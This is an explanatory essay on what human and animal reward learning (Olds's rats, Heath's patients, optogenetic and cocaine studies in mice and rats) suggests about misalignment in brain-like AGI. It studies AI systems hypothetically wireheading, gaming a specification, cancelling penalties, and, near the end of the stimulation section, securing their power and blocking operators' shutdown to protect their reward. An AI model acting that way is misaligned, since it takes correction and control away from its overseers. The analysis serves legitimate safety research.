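# Human and animal learners as evidence on misalignment in brain-like AGI

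## What brain-like AGI is, and why people and animals might tell us about it

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people do) that would learn the way many researchers believe the brain learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed the idea in detail. He hypothesizes that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no engineer has yet invented. In reinforcement learning, a learner becomes more inclined to repeat actions that lead to reward and less inclined to repeat those that lead to something bad. It is model-based when the learner also builds a model of the world and plans with it.

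Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the closest available evidence on how one might go wrong comes from people and animals. Psychologists have studied how they learn from reward since Edward Thorndike's work of 1898. The record includes behavior that would be alarming in a powerful machine, such as rats pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains and people spending years addicted to a drug. It also includes people who turn down pleasures on principle. AI safety researchers use this record to argue that a brain-like AGI would pursue goals its designers never meant it to have, which they call misalignment, though some use it to argue that the AGI might not. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely each part of a brain-like AGI would match its counterpart in human and animal learners.

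### The parts of the learner

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* (Byrnes, 2022) describes a learner with four main parts. The world model holds everything the learner has learned about how things work, including that jumping in a lake gets you wet. The reward function is the built-in rule that turns events into reward, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Value is the learner's own estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The planner generates thoughts and actions and keeps those with high value.

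On this account, the world model, the value estimates and the planner all belong to a "learning subsystem", made up mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. This subsystem knows almost nothing at birth. The reward function is built in by evolution and belongs to a "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes this arrangement as a learner with a built-in teacher.

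For example, the planner might produce the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now". Predictors trained on a lifetime of earlier thoughts, and on the tastes that followed them, forecast a sweet taste within seconds. Hard-wired circuits combine that forecast with other information, such as how hungry the body is, and rate the thought as good or bad overall. A thought rated good stays and begins to move the muscles, while one rated bad drops out and is replaced by another. Much of deciding is a series of such trials, as when someone thinks of going to the gym, rejects the idea, and thinks of the café instead. Byrnes points to Johnson and Redish's 2007 recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, in which the animals seem to imagine one route and then the other.

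The learner cannot look up what reward its reward function would give for an imagined event. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) explains that the learner finds out only when the event happens. Until then, it has to plan using its value estimates, which can be wrong or out of date.

### How reward changes value

The textbook rule for correcting value is called temporal difference learning. At each step the learner compares what it got with what it expected:

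error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the current situation

new value of the current situation = old value + (learning rate × error)

The discount is a number slightly below 1, so later reward counts for less. The error is called the reward prediction error, and the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate.

Suppose a rat walks down a corridor into a room and finds food worth 10 units. Corridor and room both start with a value of 0, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first visit, the corridor brings no reward and leads to a room valued at 0, so its error is 0. The food is unexpected, so the error in the room is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the room's value rises to 5. On the second visit, the corridor leads to a room worth 5, so the error there is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The corridor's value rises to 2.25,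 although the rat has never eaten anything there. After many visits, the room settles at 10 and the corridor at 9, the errors reach 0, and learning stops. If the food then fails to appear, the error in the room is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the values start to fall.

Neuroscientists took up the rule because the firing of some neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, closely parallels this error.

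The arithmetic determines how large the correction is, but not what gets corrected. When a rat finds food, value could go to the smell, the place or perhaps a thought the rat is having. Researchers call this choice credit assignment. Byrnes supposes that it follows crude rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the learner was thinking about just before the surprise.

Since only surprise drives the learning, the first idea that predicts a reward well tends to keep later predictors from becoming attractive. A child finds out early that candy predicts a certain pleasure. Years later, the same person reads that certain signals in the brain predict it too. By then the person already expects the pleasure, so there is no prediction error to make the brain signals attractive.

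A learner could still sometimes assign credit to the reward signal itself, and it would then come to want the signal. Getting the signal directly, without the events it was meant to track, is called wireheading. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things equal, from a strong one, wanting reward and nothing else. He is not sure that pleasure is a fair stand-in for the reward signal, but if it is, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target*, though for agents that learn without a world model.

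### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI risk often remark that evolution "wanted" one thing and people want another. The remark runs together two different mismatches.

One gap lies between what natural selection favored and what it built in as reward. Genes spread through survival and reproduction, but a reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead built in rewards for things that tended to lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. An animal can pursue these rewards even when doing so doesn't help it survive or reproduce.

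A separate mismatch arises within a single lifetime, between the evolved rewards and the goals a creature learns. No gene specifies lunch at McDonald's or one particular daughter. Hunger and affection generate reward, the person comes to value whatever their world model contained at the time, and they end up wanting that lunch and loving that child. The learned goal fitted the reward in the situations where the person learned it, but it may not fit in a new situation.

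The programmer of a brain-like AGI writes the reward function and then lets the learning run. The programmer therefore faces much the same mismatch between reward and learned goals that people and animals show. AI researchers usually call this goal misgeneralization. The mismatch between natural selection and the evolved rewards has a looser counterpart in AI, which is the gap between what the programmer intends and what the code rewards. A learner that exploits this gap to earn reward is specification gaming, like the Tetris program that learned to survive forever by pausing the game.

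Evolution is only a loose counterpart to programmers because it had no intended outcome that it could fail to achieve. It also could not inspect a creature's behavior, choose its training data or rewrite its rewards the following week. Programmers can do all of that, at least for a while, but they lose much of their control later because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release. Byrnes compares its makers to parents whose grown children have moved to a distant city and settled into habits of their own. Because evolution and programmers differ in these ways, human cases about how goals form under given rewards should teach programmers more than cases about which rewards evolution produced.

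The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" can be confusing because they are used in two ways. Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 10. The technical alignment problem*, uses "outer alignment" for the match between the designer's intention and the reward function, and "inner alignment" for the match between the reward function and the learned values. Both terms come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which compared evolution to the whole training process and a human to the trained model. In that analogy, the entire gap between genetic fitness and what humans want is a failure of inner alignment. The popular argument from evolution to AI relies on this older usage, and *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes even the argument's premise that evolution optimized people for fitness.

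### Who expects AI of this kind

Byrnes expects AI developers to converge on the brain's general design because he does not think language models will grow into general intelligence. When pressed, he has guessed that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but said it could come sooner or later than that. Others have reached related designs from the engineering side, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a route to general intelligence that bypasses language models and, according to the Asterisk essay, overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture. LeCun's design has a learned world model, a planner and a set of fixed, built-in costs, though he gives reinforcement learning a smaller part than Silver or Sutton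 would.

A language model instead gets most of its abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, then producing what it predicts. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and holds that nothing in biology resembles it. A child who sees an adult drive a car still has to want to drive, and then practice. Imitating human text gives a language model some of the common sense in that text, including an understanding of what people normally mean by their instructions. A reinforcement learner doesn't get this from its training, because it keeps whatever behavior earns reward, whether that is a clever solution or a loophole. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too, so the difference is one of degree, and some of the human evidence may also apply to these models. But how relevant that evidence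 is depends partly on Byrnes's forecast. The Asterisk essay concedes that if language models turn out to be enough for AGI, his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

In 2026 the engineers' version attracted investment. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, made a deal in June for Google Cloud computing power to build what it calls "superlearners". By September investors valued the company at $5 billion, and it was hiring DeepMind veterans to pursue superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). One of those programs, MuZero, already combines a learned model, a learned value function and planning.

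Sutton left Keen, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, in July to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the investor Sequoia Capital, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Today's networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, which has so far hindered continuous learning, but Sutton calls this problem "totally curable".

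This coverage concerns hiring, valuations, computing power and intentions, and none of it describes a machine that learns as broadly as a person does. Neither company has committed to copying the brain's reward function. For now, evidence about a mature learner of this kind has to come from people and animals.

### The dispute over the evidence

Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope think that AI safety research has badly neglected those creatures and starts instead from idealized agents. In a classic exercise, for example, researchers try to specify a machine that wants to fill the universe with diamond, and their proposed answers involve idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Yet some people do want diamonds. Something in their genes and experience led them to, so a true account of how a mind comes to care about diamonds must exist for people, but nobody knows whether one exists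 for the idealized agents.

They add a thought experiment in which an alien visitor says its species solved the alignment problem by building computers out of protein, giving them crude rewards (such as a circuit that responds to carbohydrates) and letting them learn. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details but leaves behind a few billion working computers. Any sensible researcher would put other work aside to study these computers, which stand for humans.

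Turner and Pope want to understand the mechanism that makes people kind. They are not arguing that because people are often kind, AI probably will be too. No bird can lift a ton, so a survey of birds would have made cargo planes look impossible, but the same principle keeps both in the air. Turner and Pope also find it useful that people differ so much in how they treat the weak. Picking the most caring person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, or ten successive halvings of the group. If so little selection changes the outcome so much, whatever produces care in people may be able to produce more of it.

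One critic answered that people treat each other decently partly because they are roughly equal in power, and that someone who could always crush opposition might not grow up kind. Parents and pet owners are obvious counterexamples. They show that people can care for the powerless, but not how that care comes about, which an engineer would need to know.

Paul Christiano, a longtime AI alignment researcher, has a more general objection. He doubts that reward explains human goals well enough for the comparison to work. He doesn't think people's hopes for their children or their fear of death look like products of a built-in reward function, and he adds that evolution could have used any amount of other machinery to produce the behavior it favored. Byrnes replies that the code of any model-based reinforcement learner also does many other things, such as training the world model, setting the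 network's initial layout, and housekeeping, yet people still call it a reinforcement learner. Some inborn machinery, such as the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart, also doesn't determine goals like a person's choice of career. He grants that his own picture is a conjecture and that reward is only the largest of several influences on human goals.

Part of the disagreement is about how much we should learn from a single species. Suppose the question is whether reinforcement learners usually end up caring about reward itself or about things in the world. People care a good deal about things in the world, but this is evidence only to the extent that they would have been unlikely to turn out this way if reinforcement learners usually cared about reward. A sceptic who sees an 80 percent chance that evolution would have made people this way anyway can multiply the odds that reinforcement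 learners usually care about things in the world by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. Turner has guessed 20 percent, which gives a factor of at most 5. Neither figure is based on data. The way to do better is to examine how particular cases work and find out what mechanisms other than reinforcement learning contribute.

Some scientists reject the premise. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby believe that evolution gave the mind many specialized abilities, and they reject the idea that the cortex learns everything from scratch. Followers of active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describe animals as acting to make their own predictions come true, with no separate reward to maximize. A simpler worry is that an animal's environment doesn't supply a reward the way a video game supplies points to a program. The animal has to work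 out for itself that something good has happened, and saying that "evolution designed the reward function" can name that problem without solving it. The role of dopamine is also disputed. Since 2022, the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues have argued from recordings in mice that dopamine fits working backward from a reward to its likely cause better than it fits the prediction error described above.

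The Asterisk essay offers some support for the other side. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contained an elaborate, evolved reward function while the cortex relied on learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center. These findings fit Byrnes's theory but also fit others, and the essay calls the theory far from validated in its details.

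Byrnes says the brain "clearly" does model-based reinforcement learning in a minimal sense. For example, a child who touches a hot stove comes to think of touching it as bad, and uses what he knows of the world to avoid doing it again. Byrnes thinks the brain probably does not do model-based reinforcement learning in the strict textbook sense. Much of the evidence from people and animals relies only on the minimal claim and would still hold under a new theory of dopamine, though an explanation of addiction in which a drug mimics the prediction error would not.

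### What to ask of each case

Because so much about the brain as a whole is unsettled, it makes more sense to judge the evidence case by case, mainly by asking three questions.

The same behavior can have different causes. A man who cannot stop taking a drug may have a reward function that the drug triggers directly, a habit that no longer depends on how much he values the drug, damage to the brain circuits he would use to restrain himself, or little else in his life. Until we know the cause, we cannot draw any definite conclusion about a machine from his behavior.

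Any brain-like AGI would need value estimates, credit assignment and a planner, so human and animal behavior that comes from these should carry over fairly well. The reward function, however, is up to the programmer. Nearly all reward functions that engineers have written so far are "behavior-only", meaning they depend on outward actions and results, such as winning a game or keeping a pole upright. A brain's rewards can also depend on what happens inside the head. When a young songbird practices alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song it remembers, but when it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. Byrnes believes that behavior-only rewards would always produce a badly misaligned AGI, though he admits this is a bold claim. Even if he is wrong, a human virtue that depends on rewards for certain thoughts will not appear in a machine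 whose programmers left those rewards out.

**How common is the behavior when other options exist?** An experiment with a rat alone in a bare cage with a lever shows what a rat can be brought to do, but not how often it would do it if it had other options. A working AI would have many options at any moment, and its makers would want to know how often it picked the bad one. Reassuring stories have the same weakness, because people remember the one person who refused a bribe and seldom hear how many others took it.

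## Animals and patients who can stimulate their own reward circuits

A rat with an electrode in the right part of its brain can press a lever to stimulate its own reward circuits, without getting food, warmth or company. This is the closest biological parallel to an agent with access to its own reward signal. Rats, mice and a few people have been able to stimulate themselves this way, and they have not all behaved alike.

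### Rats with a lever

The discovery came by accident in the early 1950s, when James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, aimed an electrode at a region of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep and missed. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes his account of what followed. Olds gave the rat's brain a mild shock each time it walked into corner A of a large box, and the rat kept going back there. The next day he gave it a shock for every step toward corner B, and it was there within five minutes. Later he withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms, stimulating its brain at a point halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, always stopped there, and never reached the food.

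Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. The first rat pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One shock delivered without a lever press was enough to start it pressing again.

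How fast rats pressed the pedal depended heavily on where the electrode sat. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates from about 200 presses an hour at some sites near the front of the brain to 7,000 an hour at one in the midbrain. Critics suggested that such pressing might be a kind of seizure, so Olds made rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had received no stimulation since the day before, so they must have been running to the pedal from memory. In reinforcement learning terms, the rats had learned to value the far end of the maze and retained that value overnight.

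Olds also measured how strong a shock rats would endure to stimulate themselves. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another lever for three more. Olds increased the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats tolerated far stronger shocks to reach stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated to reach food.

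Some rats seemed insatiable, but only with electrodes at certain sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times a day when it had access for one hour, and still only 1,000 times when it had access for all 24.

People often say that rats will starve for stimulation. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave food-deprived rats one lever for food and another for stimulation. According to most later accounts, the session lasted one hour a day, and the rats had no food for the other 23. Some of the rats spent the hour on stimulation and starved.

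The short session matters because a rat that spent the hour pressing the lever for stimulation lost a whole day's food and couldn't make up for it afterward. Olds had run well-fed rats for an hour a day over several months, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, and they stayed healthy enough to keep going. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats therefore show that rats can choose stimulation over food, even fatally, when they have only the same hour for both, but not that a rat with a full food bowl would ignore it until it died.

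Hunger may have made the rats stimulate themselves even more. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat whose electrode made it eat also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that going without food often raised the rate considerably. With an electrode at such a site, a rat that skipped one meal would probably have wanted the stimulation more the next day.

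### Patients with a button

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, was implanting electrodes in people's brains at about the same time. He thought that people with schizophrenia might be unable to feel pleasure, and that stimulating the septal region, toward the front of the brain, might let them feel it. In June 1952, according to The New York Review of Books, he presented results from nineteen such patients. They felt pleasure, but *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes the treatment results as unfavorable and notes that early patients suffered infections and seizures.

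Heath later let some patients stimulate their own brains. In an experiment published in 1963, his group put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button, then kept changing which electrode each one activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses this experiment as its clear example of mind control.

The patient Heath called B-19 was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre brain implant experiment sought to cure homosexuality* reports that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. For limited periods he had a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. Heath counted 1,200 presses of the button for the septal region in three hours on one occasion, and 1,500 and 900 on two others. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth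 and sexual arousal. He protested whenever Heath took the device away, and proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) quotes Heath's description of him "pleading to self-stimulate just a few more times". But his fastest rate was about 500 presses an hour, a tenth of the rate Olds's rats often reached.

Heath then used the stimulation to try to make B-19 heterosexual. He hired a prostitute and stimulated B-19's septal region while B-19 had sex with her. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) presented this as a finding with "important implications" for treating psychological disorders. According to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains*, Heath also tested a supposed brainwashing drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades.

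The abuse also makes the evidence less reliable. B-19 consented while in custody, depended on Heath for access to the button, and had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Heath recorded these reports himself, having already built a theory on septal pleasure.

Even Heath concluded, in his 1963 report on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain stimulation, describes a man with narcolepsy who for 17 weeks carried a stimulator that counted his presses. The button he used most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came, and often left him impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had reason to press it even without the pleasure.

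The most informative human case is a 48-year-old woman whom Portenoy and colleagues described in the journal Pain in 1986. Her doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their report. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued despite several episodes of racing heartbeat, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged to have her access limited, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

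A learner with a strong wireheading drive would never ask anyone to take the stimulator away. This woman's other goals were strong enough to make her ask, but they did not prevail for long. On most days an observer could not have told her from someone with the strong drive. The difference still mattered in practice, because her request gave the people around her a chance to intervene.

Doctors publish cases like hers because they are striking. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" feeling he got by switching his implant on and off. proto.life reports that doctors have seen pleading like B-19's in patients with implants for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. These reports don't show how common such behavior is, because patients who could have stimulated themselves for pleasure but didn't would not appear in the literature.

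### What the stimulation does

An electric current excites every kind of cell near the electrode tip, so Olds and Heath could not tell which ones mattered. Optogenetics solved much of this problem by letting researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on through an optical fiber.

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice use light to activate only their dopamine neurons. The mice learned to press a lever for five seconds of light, and pressed as much in a second hour as in the first. When each stimulation required three and then five presses, they pressed more and kept the number of stimulations constant. When stimulation came only if they left the lever alone, they soon pressed less. They were clearly pursuing an outcome and not just repeating a movement.

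It is less clear that they enjoyed the stimulation. Rossi and colleagues let four mice keep the light on for as long as they held the lever down. If the stimulation felt good while it lasted, the mice should have learned to hold on, but their presses got shorter. The pleasure might have come afterward, or from the sudden drop in dopamine, and the sample was small. Still, the result fits the well-known distinction in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* between "wanting", which relies on dopamine, and "liking", which comes from a few small hotspots elsewhere in the brain. Portenoy's patient described pleasure, but her electrode was in the thalamus, so her experience may not show what dopamine stimulation feels like.

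Stimulation can also change behavior immediately but with little lasting effect. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) used a laser to activate cells in the amygdala of rats near a rod that gave shocks, and the rats kept touching the rod. When the laser was turned off, their contacts fell almost at once to about 22 percent of the earlier level in one group and under 15 percent in another. Rossi's mice likewise quit pressing much faster when the light stopped than animals usually do when food stops, and nobody has a convincing explanation. Yet Olds's rats ran straight to the pedal after a night without stimulation. Stimulation seems both to store value and to arouse the animal temporarily. A reinforcement learner would have the stored value but nothing like the temporary arousal unless someone built it in.

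### Fat or stimulation

All of these animals except the starving rats had little else to do. Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, gave mice an alternative to stimulation and recorded their dopamine. They made dopamine neurons in the midbrain sensitive to light and placed a fluorescent dopamine sensor in the nucleus accumbens, one of the places where those neurons release it. A two-second light or tone told the mouse which reward was coming. When a lever slid out, the mouse pressed it and five seconds later got either a drop of fat solution or a short burst of stimulation to the dopamine neurons. The mice had not been kept hungry, so they did not need the fat.

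At first, dopamine rose when the fat arrived. As the mice learned, this rise faded and another appeared at the cue. A prediction error should behave this way, because the mouse can't predict when the cue will come, but after the cue it expects the fat. With stimulation, dopamine also came to rise at the cue, but it still rose at delivery, because the laser makes the neurons fire whether or not the mouse expects it. When Pascoli and colleagues withheld either reward, dopamine dipped when the reward was due.

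They then put out both levers at once.

| Alternative to the fat | Mice | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation | 68 | 39.7% preferred fat, 41.2% had no preference, 19.1% preferred stimulation |
| Short stimulation, then stimulation 15 times longer | 27 | 22.2% preferred fat throughout, 51.8% switched toward stimulation, 25.9% preferred stimulation throughout |
| Short stimulation, before and after a month of extra training | 29 | 69.0% preferred fat, 31.0% had no clear preference |
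| Cocaine, lower dose | 25 | 60% preferred fat, 40% had no preference |
| Cocaine, higher dose | 49 | 44.9% preferred fat, 55.1% preferred cocaine |
| Long stimulation, with a risk of foot shock | 27 | 66.7% switched to fat, 33.3% kept to stimulation |

With short stimulation, the laser produced about the same surge of dopamine in mice that preferred the stimulation as in mice that preferred the fat, but the two groups responded differently to the cues. The more strongly a mouse's dopamine rose at the fat cue compared with the stimulation cue, the more often it chose fat (a correlation of 0.55). The difference in dopamine when the rewards were delivered did not predict choice. So the size of the reward signal did not determine the value that each mouse learned from it. However, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation in choice unexplained. Pascoli and colleagues also did not alter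 the cue response to test whether choices would change, so the cue response may reflect a preference that forms elsewhere.

Lengthening the stimulation changed both the mice's dopamine responses and their choices. The average response had been somewhat larger for the fat cue than for the stimulation cue, but it was now four times as large for the stimulation cue. The dopamine surge at delivery grew by similar amounts in all three groups, including the six mice that kept choosing fat.

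More training had no such effect. A leading theory of addiction predicts otherwise. It holds that if an animal can never learn to expect a dopamine surge, the surge should keep raising the value of whatever predicts it (the next section gives the formula when discussing drugs). Pascoli and colleagues gave mice at least 500 more trials of short stimulation over a month. The cue responses did not change, and mice that had been undecided moved slightly toward the fat. This is mildly good news about runaway wireheading, although the test covered only the weak stimulation.

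The results for cocaine were similar. At the higher dose, the cocaine cue produced a dopamine response 2.4 times as large as the fat cue did, yet nearly half the mice still preferred fat. In a separate group of 29 mice, the more a mouse had preferred short stimulation, the more it tended to prefer cocaine (a correlation of 0.69), which suggests that preferences depend partly on the individual mouse and not only on the reward.

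### When stimulation comes with a shock

All 27 mice in the foot-shock test preferred long laser stimulation when it carried no risk of shock. When every third choice of it then brought a half-second shock, two thirds of the mice switched to the fat. In these mice, the dopamine response to the stimulation cue fell considerably, while the response to the laser itself stayed as large as before. In the nine that kept choosing stimulation, the cue response stayed high, as if they had not counted the shock when estimating the lever's value.

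Persistence was more common when no fat was available. Of 124 mice that could only stimulate themselves or stop, 52 (42 percent) continued despite the shocks. Earlier studies from the same laboratory had also found that roughly half do. Of the mice that chose punished stimulation over fat, 86 percent also persisted when there was no fat, but between 10 and 15 percent of the persistent mice chose the fat when it was available.

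These mice were nearly genetically identical, and sex made little difference. Pascoli and colleagues suspect epigenetic differences, meaning chemical changes that affect which genes are active, but they did not measure any. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of strengthened connections onto neurons in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, in mice that kept taking cocaine despite shocks.

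Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, found that the brains of mice that keep stimulating themselves despite shocks respond differently to the shock than the brains of mice that give up. They trained mice to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, punished every third stimulation with a shock, and sorted 38 mice into 19 that kept going and 19 that gave up. Both groups worked equally hard for stimulation and reacted to a hot plate at about the same point, so neither stronger desire nor a higher pain threshold explains the difference. The mice that kept going had stimulated themselves more during training, which may point to habit.

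In further groups of mice, Yang and colleagues recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger defensive reactions, and found that it responded less to the shocks in resistant mice. Suppressing it with a drug that acts only on neurons they had altered raised the number of resistant mice from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20. Exciting it in another group lowered the number from 12 of 24 to 7 of 24. Neither treatment changed how rewarding the stimulation was. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the circuit themselves.

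Dopamine activity during punishment can also impair learning from it. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during the first sessions in which one lever gave shocks. On later days, without the activation, these rats avoided that lever less than untreated rats did and received many more shocks.

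### How much carries over to a machine

The laser bypasses the reward function and acts directly on the signal that changes value. Any brain-like AGI would need a similar signal. If something other than its reward function drove that signal, the AGI would probably assign value to whatever its credit assignment picked out, much as the mice assigned value to the cue.

Other people gave all of these learners access to their reward circuits. Olds implanted the electrodes in his rats, and a woman being treated for pain accidentally discovered a sensation her doctors hadn't intended to produce. None of them sought direct stimulation before feeling it, as one would expect of learners that know the value of things mainly by experience. These cases show what happens after the first stimulation, when learning can be fast. Olds's rats learned to press the lever within a minute or two. An engineer would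 therefore want to ensure that a learner never gains direct access to its reward signal by accident while exploring, since one accident might be enough to make it seek that access again.

An AGI could also gain control of its reward in a way that rats can't, by reading about its own design and planning the change. People are a better comparison here. Many have heard of Olds's rats, and hardly any seek surgery that would let them stimulate their own brains. This is weak evidence that an AGI would show the same restraint, because brain surgery is dangerous and hard to arrange, while a program with the right permissions could overwrite a number with almost no effort or risk. What artificial agents have done when they could tamper with their reward is more relevant, and a later section covers it.

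The percentages should not carry over to AI. In the group of 27, making the stimulation longer raised the share that preferred it from about a quarter to more than three quarters. A laser can drive a neuron only so hard, but a reward stored as a number has no natural limit, so a machine's version of long stimulation could be far stronger than anything the mice got. But the mice had two levers and a drop of fat, whereas a working AI would have many other things to pursue. The first difference would make an AI more likely than the mice to prefer stimulating its own reward, the second would make it less likely, and the mouse data don't show which effect would be larger.

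The differences between near-identical mice seem more useful to an engineer. If the same signal can produce opposite preferences in such similar animals, separate training runs of one AGI design might also produce different values, and good behavior in one run would be weak evidence of good behavior in the next. (Exact copies of a single trained system would start out with the same values.) The cue recordings also suggest a check, because the response to the cue reflected a mouse's preference before it chose. Designers could record an AGI's value estimates directly and look for a high value on anything connected with its own reward signal, provided they could work out which of its learned concepts had that connection.

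Punishing the behavior afterward looks less dependable. Yang's resistant mice had a defensive circuit that reacted weakly to shocks, and an engineered learner may have no such separate circuit. In textbook reinforcement learning, a penalty is negative reward, so a learner that controls its own reward signal could cancel the penalty as it arrives. The experimenters did roughly this to the rats that later failed to avoid the shocks.

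Routtenberg and Lindy's rats are probably the worst guide to how a capable planner would behave. A rat may have no idea that spending an hour at the lever for brain stimulation instead of the one for food will kill it a week later. A brain-like AGI with a good world model would predict that its reward will stop if the power fails or its operators shut it down. If it wanted the signal badly enough, it would first secure its power supply and make sure its operators couldn't shut it down.

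## Drug self-administration, with and without an alternative

Cocaine, heroin and nicotine all raise dopamine, so they have some of the same effects as the electrodes and lasers, along with many others in the body. For decades, researchers have let rats and monkeys inject themselves by pressing a lever that pumps the drug into a vein. The best-known results come from animals that had little to do except take the drug. When researchers put another reward in the cage, most rats chose it over cocaine.

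### Round-the-clock access

Johanson, Balster and Bonese (1976), in *Self-administration of psychomotor stimulant drugs*, gave rhesus monkeys access to cocaine and other stimulants nearly all day. The monkeys ate little, and some died within days. Bozarth and Wise (1985), in *Toxicity associated with long-term intravenous heroin and cocaine self-administration in the rat*, gave rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin for 30 days. Ninety percent of the cocaine rats died, compared with 36 percent of the heroin rats. The cocaine rats took the drug in binges with short breaks, stopped grooming, and lost up to 47 percent of their body weight. The heroin rats slowly increased their intake over the first two weeks but kept grooming and held their weight.

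A drug's death rate reflects how poisonous it is as well as how much the animal wants it. Cocaine suppresses appetite and can cause convulsions, and a rat cannot know this, so the deaths in these experiments are weak support for the popular belief they gave rise to, that a rat will knowingly take cocaine until it dies. The healthier heroin rats show that an animal can have constant access to an addictive drug without neglecting everything else. Because the cages contained little else of interest, neither experiment shows how much the animals would have given up for the drug.

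### Sweet water or cocaine

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats a second lever alongside the one that injected cocaine. Pressing it gave them 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. Each day they tried each lever twice, then chose one or the other eight times, ten minutes apart. By the second day they tended to choose the sweet water, and in the end 94 percent preferred it.

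The rats did want cocaine. Other rats came to choose the cocaine lever when the alternative was nothing or plain water. But raising the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, did not weaken the preference for sweet water. The preference grew stronger when each reward required eight presses instead of two.

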